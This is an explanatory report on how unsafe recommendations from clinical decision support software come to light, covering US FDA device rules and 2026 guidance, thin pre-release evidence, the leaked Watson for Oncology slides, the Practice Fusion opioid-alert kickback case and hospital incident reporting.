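# How unsafe recommendations from clinical AI are discovered and acted upon

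## What clinical AI recommends and who must watch it after release

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as an alert, a risk score or a suggested treatment. Some CDS applies short, simple rules, and some uses statistical models trained on the records or scans of very large numbers of people. Some of the advice is wrong in ways that could hurt patients. How people discover these errors depends partly on how the software works and partly, in the United States, on whether the law counts it as a medical device.

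The simplest kind of clinical AI is the fixed-rule alert. For example, when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, the software warns if the patient's potassium is low, which makes digoxin more toxic. A person wrote that rule, and the same inputs always produce the same warning. A predictive score uses patterns in past patients' data to estimate the chance that a patient has or will develop a condition. Hospitals use such scores to look for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and sound an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Image analysis software reports what a scan shows, such as whether a stroke comes from a clot or a bleed, because the treatment for one can kill a patient with the other.

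The newest tools are built on language models and produce text, such as summaries, draft reports and answers to clinical questions. The imaging software company Aidoc and a subsidiary of the group Radiology Partners are each developing a feature that interprets chest X-rays and drafts the radiologist's report, according to MedTech Dive. Such tools are harder to test than a rule about potassium because their output can vary from one use to the next and some of it is fluent but false. By September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. None used generative AI, the category that includes language models.

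### What makes a recommendation unsafe

A recommendation is unsafe if it could harm a patient whose clinician follows it. An alert that fails to fire, or a low score that reassures a doctor about a very sick patient, also counts as unsafe because it can do as much harm as a wrong dose.

One cause of unsafe recommendations is a rule whose medical content was wrong from the start or has become outdated. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers keep sources up to date and show users where the information comes from. Every patient who fits the rule gets the same bad advice, so a single pharmacist can expose the problem from one case by checking the current drug label.

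Poor performance in a new population is much harder to see. If a model gives a patient a 10% risk of a complication and the patient then has it, that doesn't show the model was wrong, because about one in ten such patients should have it. No individual doctor has the count across many patients needed to show that the scores are too low for a group such as pregnant women, on whom the developer may never have tested the model.

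Software and data faults can also make recommendations unsafe, even when the medical reasoning is sound. For example, a laboratory result fails to arrive and the model treats the gap as a normal value, or an interface sends a weight in pounds where the model expects kilograms. These faults can begin suddenly after an update, in a system that has worked well for years.

The last cause is misuse of a correct output. A score that accurately estimates heart risk over several years does not show whether someone with chest pain can go home tonight. A clinician may also assume that a dose is right because a drug-interaction checker raises no alert, even though the checker does not check doses. The FDA discusses a related tendency, automation bias, in which people rely too much on automated suggestions and so follow incorrect advice or fail to act because nothing prompted them to. The agency adds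 that the bias gets worse when a decision is urgent, because the user has no time to weigh other information.

Clinicians at the bedside may be unable to tell these causes apart. If a sepsis alarm fails to sound for a patient on dialysis, the training data may have included too few dialysis patients, the software may be misreading a laboratory field, or a nurse may have muted the alarm. The right repair depends on the cause. Retraining the model won't fix a broken interface, and neither retraining nor repairing the interface will help if the software worked as its maker intended and the user misunderstood it.

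### From an error to its correction

Several things have to happen before anyone fixes an unsafe recommendation:

1. Someone notices that the advice was wrong, or that it was missing.
2. Someone links the error to the software, as opposed to bad luck or a colleague's judgement.
3. Someone reports it to a person who can do something with the report.
4. Someone who sees many cases recognises a pattern.
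5. Someone investigates the cause.
6. Someone with the authority to do so corrects the software, restricts it or switches it off.

If a sepsis alarm fails to sound as a patient deteriorates, the team may treat the infection late and record only a late diagnosis. Nobody writes down that the alarm should have sounded, because nobody noticed the failure. It therefore goes unreported, however good the regulator's database is.

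Moderate losses at each step compound into a large one. If each step succeeded 70% of the time (a figure invented for illustration), independently of the others, only about 12% of errors would get through all six (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). Real faults also recur, so somebody has many chances to follow up a common fault but may have only two or three to follow up a rare one.

Company documents, complaints, independent studies, reports to regulators and continuous monitoring can all help people discover unsafe recommendations and act on them, but each channel tends to fail at a different point in that process. The best way to judge a channel is by where it fails, because one that is excellent at spotting patterns may still leave nobody with a duty to act on them.

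### Which software counts as a medical device

In the United States the third step is sometimes a legal duty. The manufacturer of a medical device must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve it. The maker of software that falls outside the definition of a device has no such duty. Congress drew the line in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016. The act takes a piece of decision support out of the definition if it meets all four of these criteria:

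1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (equipment that tests samples such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
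3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them in deciding about an individual patient.

Software that passes the test is "non-device CDS". The test applies to each function separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions. The criteria do not include whether a function uses AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026), a law firm advisory, points out that the FDA has so far asked whether the professional can understand the basis of a recommendation, regardless of the technique that produced it.

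The digoxin flag shows how a function can meet all four criteria. Its input is a single potassium result, which the FDA treats as medical information, so it meets the first two. The FDA would treat a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern instead. The flag meets the third criterion because it notifies the prescriber, who decides what to do. It should meet the fourth if the screen shows the potassium value and the laboratory's normal range, because the prescriber can then check the reasoning in a few seconds. The FDA lists this flag as an example of a non-device function, provided it meets the fourth criterion. If the flag stops appearing, device law does not require its maker to report the failure.

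The sepsis alarm may use much the same record, including potassium, but it is a device. In the agency's analysis, it fails the third or fourth criterion because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. A clinician responding to an alarm is unlikely to have time to review its basis.

In some cases, whether software counts as a device depends on what it discloses, rather than on the urgency and danger that seem to separate the earlier examples. The guidance describes two similar products that rank treatments for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies for outcomes in similar people. The one that ranks cancer drugs is non-device CDS because it gives the clinician the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and displays the warnings from the drug labels. The one that ranks depression treatments is a device because it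 leaves these out, even though choosing a depression treatment is hardly more dangerous than choosing chemotherapy. The reasoning is that clinicians who can check the advice will catch the errors, so the law in effect makes them responsible for watching non-device software. This asks a lot of clinicians, since the same guidance describes them as prone to automation bias.

Decision support for patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, though under separate policies the FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk products. General-purpose chatbots are currently outside the FDA's oversight, MedTech Dive reported, even though people ask them about their health.

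#### The January 2026 policy on single recommendations

The third criterion has caused the most argument. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software that offered only one output, rather than a list of options, as a device. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics including the current chairman of the Senate health committee said that this and other conditions had no clear basis in the statute and held back useful products. The FDA issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January.

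Under the new policy, a function that gives a specific output or directive still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements of device law. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The agency would still regulate this software if it also analyzed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. The FDA also does not intend to enforce the requirements for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, unless the prediction covers the next 24 hours.

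This creates a middle category of software that is legally a device but that the FDA has chosen to leave alone. The reporting duty remains in the statute, but a maker who ignores it need not expect the agency to object. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) describes the arrangement as policy, not law, and questions whether it will survive a change of administration. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual to make changes of this size without asking for public comment. Arnold & Porter raised the possibility of a court challenge on that ground, but allowed that the informal procedure might mean the FDA did not consider the change large.

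The larger difficulty is that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate". An analysis in the National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate option. The condition is also close to circular when applied to detecting errors. If the software recommends the wrong antibiotic, that was not the only appropriate option, and the case for leniency fails for that patient. But nobody can know this until someone discovers the mistake, and the policy relaxes one of the duties that would reveal such mistakes.

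Congress allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to return a non-device software function to device status if the Secretary finds, after notice and a comment period, that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. That finding requires evidence of harm, which manufacturers of non-device software do not have to supply.

### Why many faults appear only after release

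Non-device CDS reaches hospitals without FDA review, so any testing is left to its developer and buyers. The FDA does review devices, but mostly through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, but not to run a new trial in patients. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found reports of a formal clinical trial for only 8.6% of the devices it covered. For 68.6%, the only reported testing was a retrospective analysis, meaning a test on existing data, and 22.8% had no reported clinical testing.

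The tests that do exist tend to be small. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found six that reported a randomised trial. Fewer than half of the 691 devices had a reported sample size, and the median was 300. A fault that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 74% chance of never appearing in a test of that size (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), but a hospital group that runs the software on 100,000 patients a year would see it about 100 times. The problem is worse for small groups of patients. If a minority group makes up 5% of the test sample, that is 15 people, and perhaps three of them have the disease in question. Three people are too few to estimate sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the system flags.

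*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) is the widest count of the evidence. It covers every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The researchers looked for linked trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, and for publications. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices. Of those 34, 12 had posted results, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had a main endpoint that the researchers counted as patient-centred: death, major illness, readmission, quality of life, the ability to function, or symptoms that affect daily life. For 28 of the 34, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate.

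An accurate system can still fail to help patients. A stroke detector may identify every clot in an archive of scans but make no difference on a ward where its alerts go to a phone nobody is carrying. Retrospective tests can detect neither this problem nor misuse, because no clinician acts on the output. The registered trials also provide little evidence about who might be at risk. Only nine of the 34 reported any subgroup analysis, three of them by race or ethnicity and none by language, and 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer.

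The figure of three is best read as a minimum, because Abulibdeh and colleagues counted only public, registered evidence. They acknowledge that they may have missed manufacturers' internal studies, unregistered studies, and trials whose links they could not access. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would still be about 2% of the total. They classified four of the 34 trials as retrospective. They had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the gap may be common to medical devices in general. The count also covers only authorised devices, so it leaves out non-device CDS.

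Clinical AI would need monitoring after release even if trials improved. Developers issue updates, hospitals change their record systems, and drift, a change in patients, data or practice after release, can alter performance even if the model itself hasn't changed. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper asking how it should assess generative AI devices before release and monitor them afterwards. One idea in the paper, MedTech Dive reported, is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for more monitoring once it is in use. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI* by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

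People still disagree about who should do the monitoring. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors ought to supply products that keep working well and that in her experience "that's not always happening". She also expects hospitals to vet the tools and use them responsibly. Some academic medical centres build their own models, so they are both developers and users. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has argued that Congress should write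 separate rules for those models because neither commercial device regulation nor a lack of regulation suits them.

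## Company documents, leaks and legal investigations

The maker of a clinical AI system is often the first to be able to tell that its advice is unsafe, because it receives complaints from every customer and runs its own tests, while a doctor knows only about one hospital's patients. Outsiders usually learn what the company knows only if its documents are leaked or an official with legal power demands them. A leak exposed the faults of Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals to recommend cancer treatments. A federal investigation revealed that a drug company had paid Practice Fusion, a medical records company, to build an alert to increase opioid prescriptions.

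### Watson for Oncology

In 2012 IBM made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a New York hospital, to train its Watson software to help treat cancer patients. The main account of what followed is *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) by STAT, a health news outlet that had seen parts of two internal slide presentations.

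MSK told STAT that the developers started with the records of past patients in 2014, but that IBM then switched to "synthetic" cases, which are hypothetical patients made up by MSK's doctors. MSK defended the switch by saying that old records can teach outdated care because treatment standards change quickly, and that made-up cases can cover more treatments than the hospital's own patients received. But made-up patients have no outcomes, so the software could learn only which treatment a doctor would have chosen. Just one or two doctors trained it for each type of cancer, so a hospital abroad would get the preferences of those New York specialists. By July 2017 the doctors had used 635 cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer.

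IBM described the product differently in public. In February 2017, its website referred to "thousands of historical cases", and about two months before STAT's report, a senior vice president still said that Watson had taken in all of MSK's historical patient data.

Andrew Norden, an oncologist and the deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, gave the two presentations on 26 June and 27 July 2017. Managers across the division saw them. Norden reported that customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Some recommendations did not follow the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which many American oncologists consult. A doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida had told IBM that the hospital bought the product partly for marketing and couldn't use it for most cases. Developers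 and oncologists inside IBM had confided to Norden that the product was "very limited".

Norden also criticised the evidence IBM showed to customers. IBM and its partners had published studies of "concordance", or how often Watson agreed with oncologists, and Norden wrote that the studies' design made negative findings unlikely. Norden warned that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best and have serious adverse business consequences at worst". In the same month as the first presentation, the head of Watson Health told STAT that doctors would revolt if IBM took the product away.

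Norden left IBM in August 2017. In September STAT reported complaints from doctors in several countries that Watson's advice often didn't suit their patients. On 25 July 2018, about a year after Norden presented the slides, STAT published what it had learned from them.

#### The bleeding patient

The best-known example from the slides involves a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy together with bevacizumab (Avastin). The drug's label has a boxed warning that it can cause severe or fatal haemorrhage, and doctors should not give it to patients who are bleeding seriously.

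The bleeding patient was probably a test case. MSK, IBM's partner, told STAT that it believed the recommendation came from IBM's testing of the system and that no real patient had received it, but IBM's own replies to the press did not address the case. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* applied MSK's statement to all the unsafe recommendations in the slides, whereas STAT had reported it only for the bleeding patient.

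STAT wrote that the documents contained no mention of actual harm to patients. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) turned this into a statement that no patients were harmed, and Healthcare Dive cited STAT for the claim that no patients had died as a result of the advice. STAT's finding doesn't support either claim, because Norden's presentation was about how IBM had trained the product and what customers thought of it, and could easily have left out patients' outcomes even if some had been bad.

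#### The replies and the end of the business

IBM told STAT that it had improved the software in response to feedback, with 11 releases in the past year that added national guidelines for several cancers. It told Fortune, which published Morris's article, that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation". The complaint about timeliness is partly fair, since the slides were a year old by then. Norden had proposed either adding more training cases, with minimum numbers set on statisticians' advice, or drawing recommendations from standard guidelines and adapting them to each country. IBM's mention of national guidelines suggests that it had moved somewhat towards the second option, but STAT could not establish whether the company had adopted either. MSK said the criticisms reflected a robust development process, and that Watson offered safe options but could not replace a doctor's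 judgement.

A major hospital ended its work with Watson's oncology system, and other customers left Watson Health in later years, according to TechTarget. An analyst it quoted thought the business never recovered from its early missteps in cancer care. Ridley (2022), in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, reported that IBM had agreed to sell the division's data and analytics businesses, but not the core Watson technology, to Francisco Partners. GovConWire's list of products in the sale did not include Watson for Oncology. Francisco Partners completed the deal by July 2022 and named the new company Merative, Imaging Technology News (2022) reported.

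### Practice Fusion

Practice Fusion gave doctors' offices free electronic records software and earned money in other ways, including charging drug companies to build alerts into it. The fullest source on the opioid alert is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion has admitted is true. It refers to the drug company that paid for the alert only as "Pharma Co. X". Insurance Journal's *Opioid Kickback Probe Cites OxyContin Maker Purdue Pharma* (2020), a Reuters story citing unnamed sources, identified the company as Purdue, and the department later named Purdue as the payer in a charging document.

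Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in autumn 2013. One early idea was a tool to help doctors judge whether a patient was at risk of abusing opioids. The companies dropped it and designed an alert to sell more extended-release opioids, long-acting drugs that carry a greater risk of overdose than immediate-release ones. Practice Fusion's staff forecast that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. One employee told colleagues to keep the forecast out of the written proposal and explain it to Purdue in person.

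The $959,700 contract took effect on 1 March 2016. Two weeks later the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published guidelines on opioids for chronic pain. The CDC advised doctors to prefer other treatments and to use immediate-release opioids when starting a patient on the drugs. People at both companies who were designing the alert read the guidelines but did not include the recommendations in it.

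The alert went live on 6 July 2016 and worked in three stages:

1. It prompted the doctor to record a pain score from zero to ten.
2. If a patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
3. If the patient had scored four or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire, it prompted the doctor to record a treatment plan from a menu.

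The menu listed opioids, including extended-release ones, alongside physical therapy, paracetamol and referral to a specialist, with no guidance on which option suited the patient. This made the alert much harder to recognise as unsafe than Watson's advice on bevacizumab. An oncologist can recognise that a drug is dangerous for a bleeding patient, but a family doctor reading this menu saw only treatments that are appropriate for some patients.

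On 14 December 2016, Practice Fusion's staff presented early results at Purdue's headquarters. The alert had already fired during 21 million visits, and they reported a "general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. Their figures also showed that pain had fallen in only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids, the lowest share for any treatment they compared. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting expressed reservations and considered pausing the programme, but it continued. The materials Practice Fusion then supplied for Purdue's legal review left out the programme's commercial purpose.

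The published evidence, by contrast, suggested that the alert reduced opioid use. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's (2020) criminal charge, the companies showed a poster at a public symposium reporting that the share of care plans mentioning opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. They did not analyse what doctors had prescribed.

#### How investigators found the scheme

The US Attorney's Office in Vermont sent Practice Fusion its first civil demand for documents in March 2017, according to *Allscripts' Practice Fusion hit with grand jury subpoena over meaningful use claims* in Becker's Hospital Review. Allscripts, a larger records company, bought Practice Fusion in February 2018. JD Supra reported that Allscripts disclosed six civil demands and subpoenas up to January 2019, and a grand jury subpoena in March 2019. The investigation concerned whether Practice Fusion had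 properly obtained federal certification for its software, and the grand jury subpoena also covered kickbacks and patient privacy.

No whistleblower is a party to the civil settlement, which suggests that the case did not begin with a whistleblower's lawsuit, though an insider may still have tipped off prosecutors. The same Vermont office had already pursued another records company, eClinicalWorks, and at least three government lawyers worked on both cases. Most likely, prosecutors who already knew the industry asked about certification and found the kickbacks in the documents they obtained.

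According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), Practice Fusion repeatedly told the government it had found nothing troubling and tried to limit the documents it handed over. In November 2018 prosecutors told the company in writing that they did not regard it as cooperating, and they then ran part of the investigation covertly. The company began to cooperate only after prosecutors told it in spring 2019 that they were ready to charge it, and it removed all its sponsored alerts. The opioid alert came down in about April 2019, after firing more than 230 million times.

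The public learned of the secret deal from the settlement, as the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) reported that week. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* announced the terms on 27 January 2020: a criminal fine of $25.4 million, forfeiture of the $959,700 fee, and $118.6 million to settle civil claims. The civil settlement also covered 13 other sponsored alerts and the certification claims, so the $145 million total is a poor measure of the harm done by the opioid alert. The civil claims remain allegations except where the company admitted the conduct in the criminal case.

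Practice Fusion also had to publish the underlying documents and hire an outside organisation to approve any future sponsored alert. In August 2021, prosecutors complained that this organisation had resigned and that Practice Fusion had neither replaced it nor given it enough access to information and witnesses. The company denied any breach. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement & Release Agreement* (2022), it paid $200,000 without admitting a breach and accepted an 11-week extension of its obligations.

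### Why the knowledge stayed inside

The specialists who used Watson were often the first to notice its bad advice, because they could tell when a treatment was wrong. They complained to IBM, but each hospital knew mainly about its own cases. Norden was in a position to see that the complaints formed a pattern and that the training method could explain it.

Employees were the first to know about the problem in the Practice Fusion case. In April 2014, more than two years before the alert went live, a colleague warned a salesperson by email that indicating that a drug company had influenced clinical decisions with sponsorship money would have "legal implications". By the end of November 2016, about 97,000 healthcare providers had seen the alert, with no notice on the screen that a drug company's marketing department had paid for it.

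Money discouraged both companies from speaking up. Norden described a proper study as a business risk, and a Practice Fusion email from April 2015 mentioned an "urgency" to bring in revenue. Research that looked independent also helped keep outsiders from asking questions. IBM had its concordance studies, and a Practice Fusion executive wrote that the goal was to sell the alert "as a study" and get commercial funding for it.

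STAT could not force IBM to hand over anything, so it depended on somebody passing it the slides and could report only on the portions it saw. But it didn't have to prove that anyone had broken the law before it published. Nothing in the slides suggests that training software on too few cases was a crime, so a prosecutor might never have asked for them.

Prosecutors can obtain records from more than one company, even when every insider keeps quiet. They quoted internal emails from both Practice Fusion and Purdue, so the public can read what the buyer of the alert wanted and what the seller promised. The website that Practice Fusion had to set up links to more than 400 documents, according to *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont. For Watson, the public has a journalist's account of parts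 of two presentations.

### What courts and whistleblowers can reach

The main American whistleblower law in this area, the False Claims Act, lets a private person sue a company on the government's behalf for causing false claims for federal money, and keep a share of whatever the government recovers. The eClinicalWorks case began with such a suit, filed by Brendan Delaney. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days while the government investigates and decides whether to take over the case, and judges often extend that period. Delaney's suit has a 2015 case number and was still under seal when the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *United States' Complaint in Intervention*.

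The act could be used against Practice Fusion because Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, paid for many of the prescriptions. Prosecutors argued that kickbacks tainted those prescriptions and so made the bills for them false claims. Most unsafe recommendations give prosecutors no such basis for a case. If a sepsis model misses patients on dialysis because its developer had too little data about them, the developer has made an honest mistake, which is not fraud. The same is true of an outdated dosing rule or a broken laboratory feed, unless the company knew about the fault and lied to get paid. An IBM employee who thought that 106 ovarian cancer cases were too few would probably have had nothing to report under this law.

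Injured patients can sue the software's maker, as some have over the TruDi surgical navigation system, and a court can then order the company to produce internal records. But a patient has to suspect the software before suing, and few patients know which software advised their doctor. Judges may keep commercially sensitive documents confidential, and companies often settle before a trial would make their records public.

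Legal investigations are slow partly because of what prosecutors have to prove. To convict Practice Fusion of taking kickbacks, they needed evidence that it had acted knowingly and wilfully, so they had to collect years of emails from a company that resisted. Doctors kept using the alert in the meantime. If it fired at a steady rate, it fired about 170 million times between the first civil demand and its removal. Prosecutors may not have known about the alert for much of that period, so they couldn't necessarily have stopped all of those firings, but the figure shows how little an investigation protects patients while it remains secret. The investigation also didn't deter the company from similar deals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* lists one signed on 17 August 2017, five months after the first demand.

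### Counting patients from company documents

Internal documents are strong evidence of what a company knew and when, but much weaker evidence of how many people its software hurt. Norden's slides, for example, as STAT described them, contain examples of the advice and a judgement that it was "often inaccurate", but no error rate.

In the statement to Fortune, IBM said that its oncology and genomics products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients, almost double the number at the end of 2017. The figure covers more than one product and counts patients for whom someone used the software, whatever the advice was. To estimate harm, a researcher would also need to know how often the advice was unsafe, how often doctors followed the unsafe advice, and what then happened to the patients. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of the 84,000 received an unsafe recommendation and doctors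 followed one in ten of those. Doctors would then have followed unsafe advice for 84 patients. With equally hypothetical rates of 10% and one in two, the number would be 4,200. The leaked slides are compatible with either total, and also with none if oncologists spotted every bad recommendation.

The person who wrote a document may also have been making a case, and someone making a case tends to choose the worst examples. Norden was arguing for changes to the product, including closer work with Cota, a data company that Norden joined weeks later. This doesn't make the examples false, and STAT had independently heard similar complaints from doctors. Customers' public comments have the opposite bias. Within days of one of the presentations, Gizmodo interviewed an oncologist at Jupiter Hospital, the source of the harshest complaint in the slides. IBM had arranged the interview, and the oncologist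 mildly described Watson as sometimes useful as an extra opinion when the hospital's doctors disagreed.

The Practice Fusion documents come closer to a count, because the company logged how often the alert fired. Prosecutors alleged that the alert led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions for extended-release opioids. They based this on the finding that providers who received the alert prescribed these drugs at a higher rate than providers who did not. This comparison may overstate the alert's effect, because its later stages fired for patients with repeated or chronic pain, and a doctor who sees many such patients would probably prescribe more opioids anyway. A 2016 document from Purdue mentions a test group and a control group of providers. The estimate would be more convincing if the companies had formed these groups at random, but the charge does not explain how they formed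 them.

Even if the estimate is right, no individual doctor could have noticed the effect. For example, 50,000 additional prescriptions would be one for every 4,600 alerts.

The estimate is also missing from the facts that Practice Fusion admitted. Under the deferred prosecution agreement, the company would have to admit to the tens of thousands of prescriptions only if prosecutors found that it had broken the agreement and failed to put things right. In the negotiated settlement, the company admitted its conduct but avoided admitting the number that would matter most to a safety researcher. Even that number would not show how many patients were harmed. To find out how many became addicted or overdosed because of the alert, someone would have to link the alert's logs to pharmacy and death records and compare similar patients whose doctors never saw it. The civil settlement left open any liability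 for personal injury, but a patient who sued would have to show that the alert had changed what their own doctor prescribed.

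## Complaints and incident reports from clinicians and patients

Clinicians and patients can complain about unsafe advice as soon as they notice it. Their complaints have exposed faults such as a symptom checker missing signs of serious illness and software writing a false diagnosis into a patient's record. But a complaint protects other patients only if someone links the error to the software and tells a person who can correct it. Hospitals designed their reporting systems for human error, so these systems often don't record the software's part in a mistake.

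### From the bedside to the vendor

When a nurse notices that a program has suggested the wrong dose, the quickest response is to give the right dose and carry on, but then nobody else hears about the error. If the nurse reports it, the report normally goes into the hospital's incident system, an electronic form for recording injuries, errors and near misses (errors caught before they reached a patient). The nurse describes the event and picks a cause from a menu, and a patient safety manager decides whether to investigate.

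If the menu in an incident-reporting system doesn't mention AI, the manager may file the report as a medication error, remind the ward to check doses, and close the case. Duke Health, a North Carolina hospital group that manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a flag to its system so staff can indicate that an algorithm was involved, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). Clinicians who understand AI help review some of these reports. MedStar Health, another hospital group, has a similar option, but Raj Ratwani, who directs its centre for human factors research, called it "a weak solution" because staff often blame a problem on something other than the AI that caused it.

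When staff trace an error to a commercial product, they usually need the vendor to fix it. The vendor can also check whether other hospitals have the same fault. But Ratwani said that contracts for electronic records typically leave all the liability with the hospital, and the same seems to be happening with AI. A vendor with that protection has less to lose by giving a complaint low priority.

The hospital can also send its report to a patient safety organisation, a US body that collects and studies confidential safety reports from healthcare providers. It can spot a fault that several hospitals have each seen once, but it can't order a vendor to fix the fault, as a regulator sometimes can. US law requires reports to the FDA about some device failures, but not about clinical decision support software that doesn't legally count as a medical device.

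Nobody has measured how many AI errors get through each of these stages, but the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has measured something similar for hospital harm in general. Its reviewers found 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, and it then asked the hospitals what they had done about them. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, reported that half the events had never entered an incident system or any other surveillance system.

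Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* covers 266 harm events that hospitals answered questions about. Hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and inspectors couldn't tell for the other 16%. The inspectors had enough information to follow up 48 of the captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these and made changes after 11. If those 48 were typical of captured events, about 8% of the harm events led to a change (94/266 × 11/48 ≈ 0.08), or about 12% if hospitals had captured all the unclear ones.

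Hospital staff missed many events because they did not think of them as harm, and missed others because they found it hard to tell the harm from the patient's disease, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. A missing sepsis alert would be easy to overlook because the resulting harm could look like the disease itself.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals reported 12 of the 94 harm events they had captured to an outside body. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94, and they reported five of those. They reported the other seven voluntarily. These data are old and cover all kinds of harm, and hospitals had improved since 2012, when OIG found that they missed 86% of events. Still, there is no obvious reason why hospitals would do better with AI errors, which are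 harder to recognise than a fall or an infected wound.

### A sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, told the Wall Street Journal in June 2023 about an alert that flagged one of her patients for sepsis. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, she was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. This is plausible, since leukaemia changes the white blood cell count, which clinicians also use to look for infection. Beebe understood that she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. So she drew blood for a test, which came back negative but added to the patient's costs and exposed him to a risk of infection.

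UC Davis described its rules differently, telling the Journal that staff should treat the blood test as a recommendation and that nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care. Both accounts may be honest, because a hospital's written policy can allow discretion that a nurse doesn't believe she has. Managers who check compliance will then find that nurses are following the protocol, and may conclude that the nurses trust the alert.

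The published accounts mention no incident report about this patient and no change to the alert. A year later, Beebe told *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024* (2024), published by the union National Nurses United, that "everybody on my unit knows the sepsis warning system is not helpful". She also said the alarm had never sounded for some patients she sent to intensive care. Beebe represents the union at the hospital, and the union campaigns for limits on AI, so she is not a neutral witness. But if she is right about her colleagues, the whole unit had known about the problem for some time and the alert was still running.

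One negative test does not show that the software malfunctioned, because any sepsis alarm sensitive enough to catch most cases will also flag some patients who don't have sepsis. Beebe's colleagues had probably seen enough leukaemia patients between them to judge how well the alert worked for this group, but each incident form records only one event.

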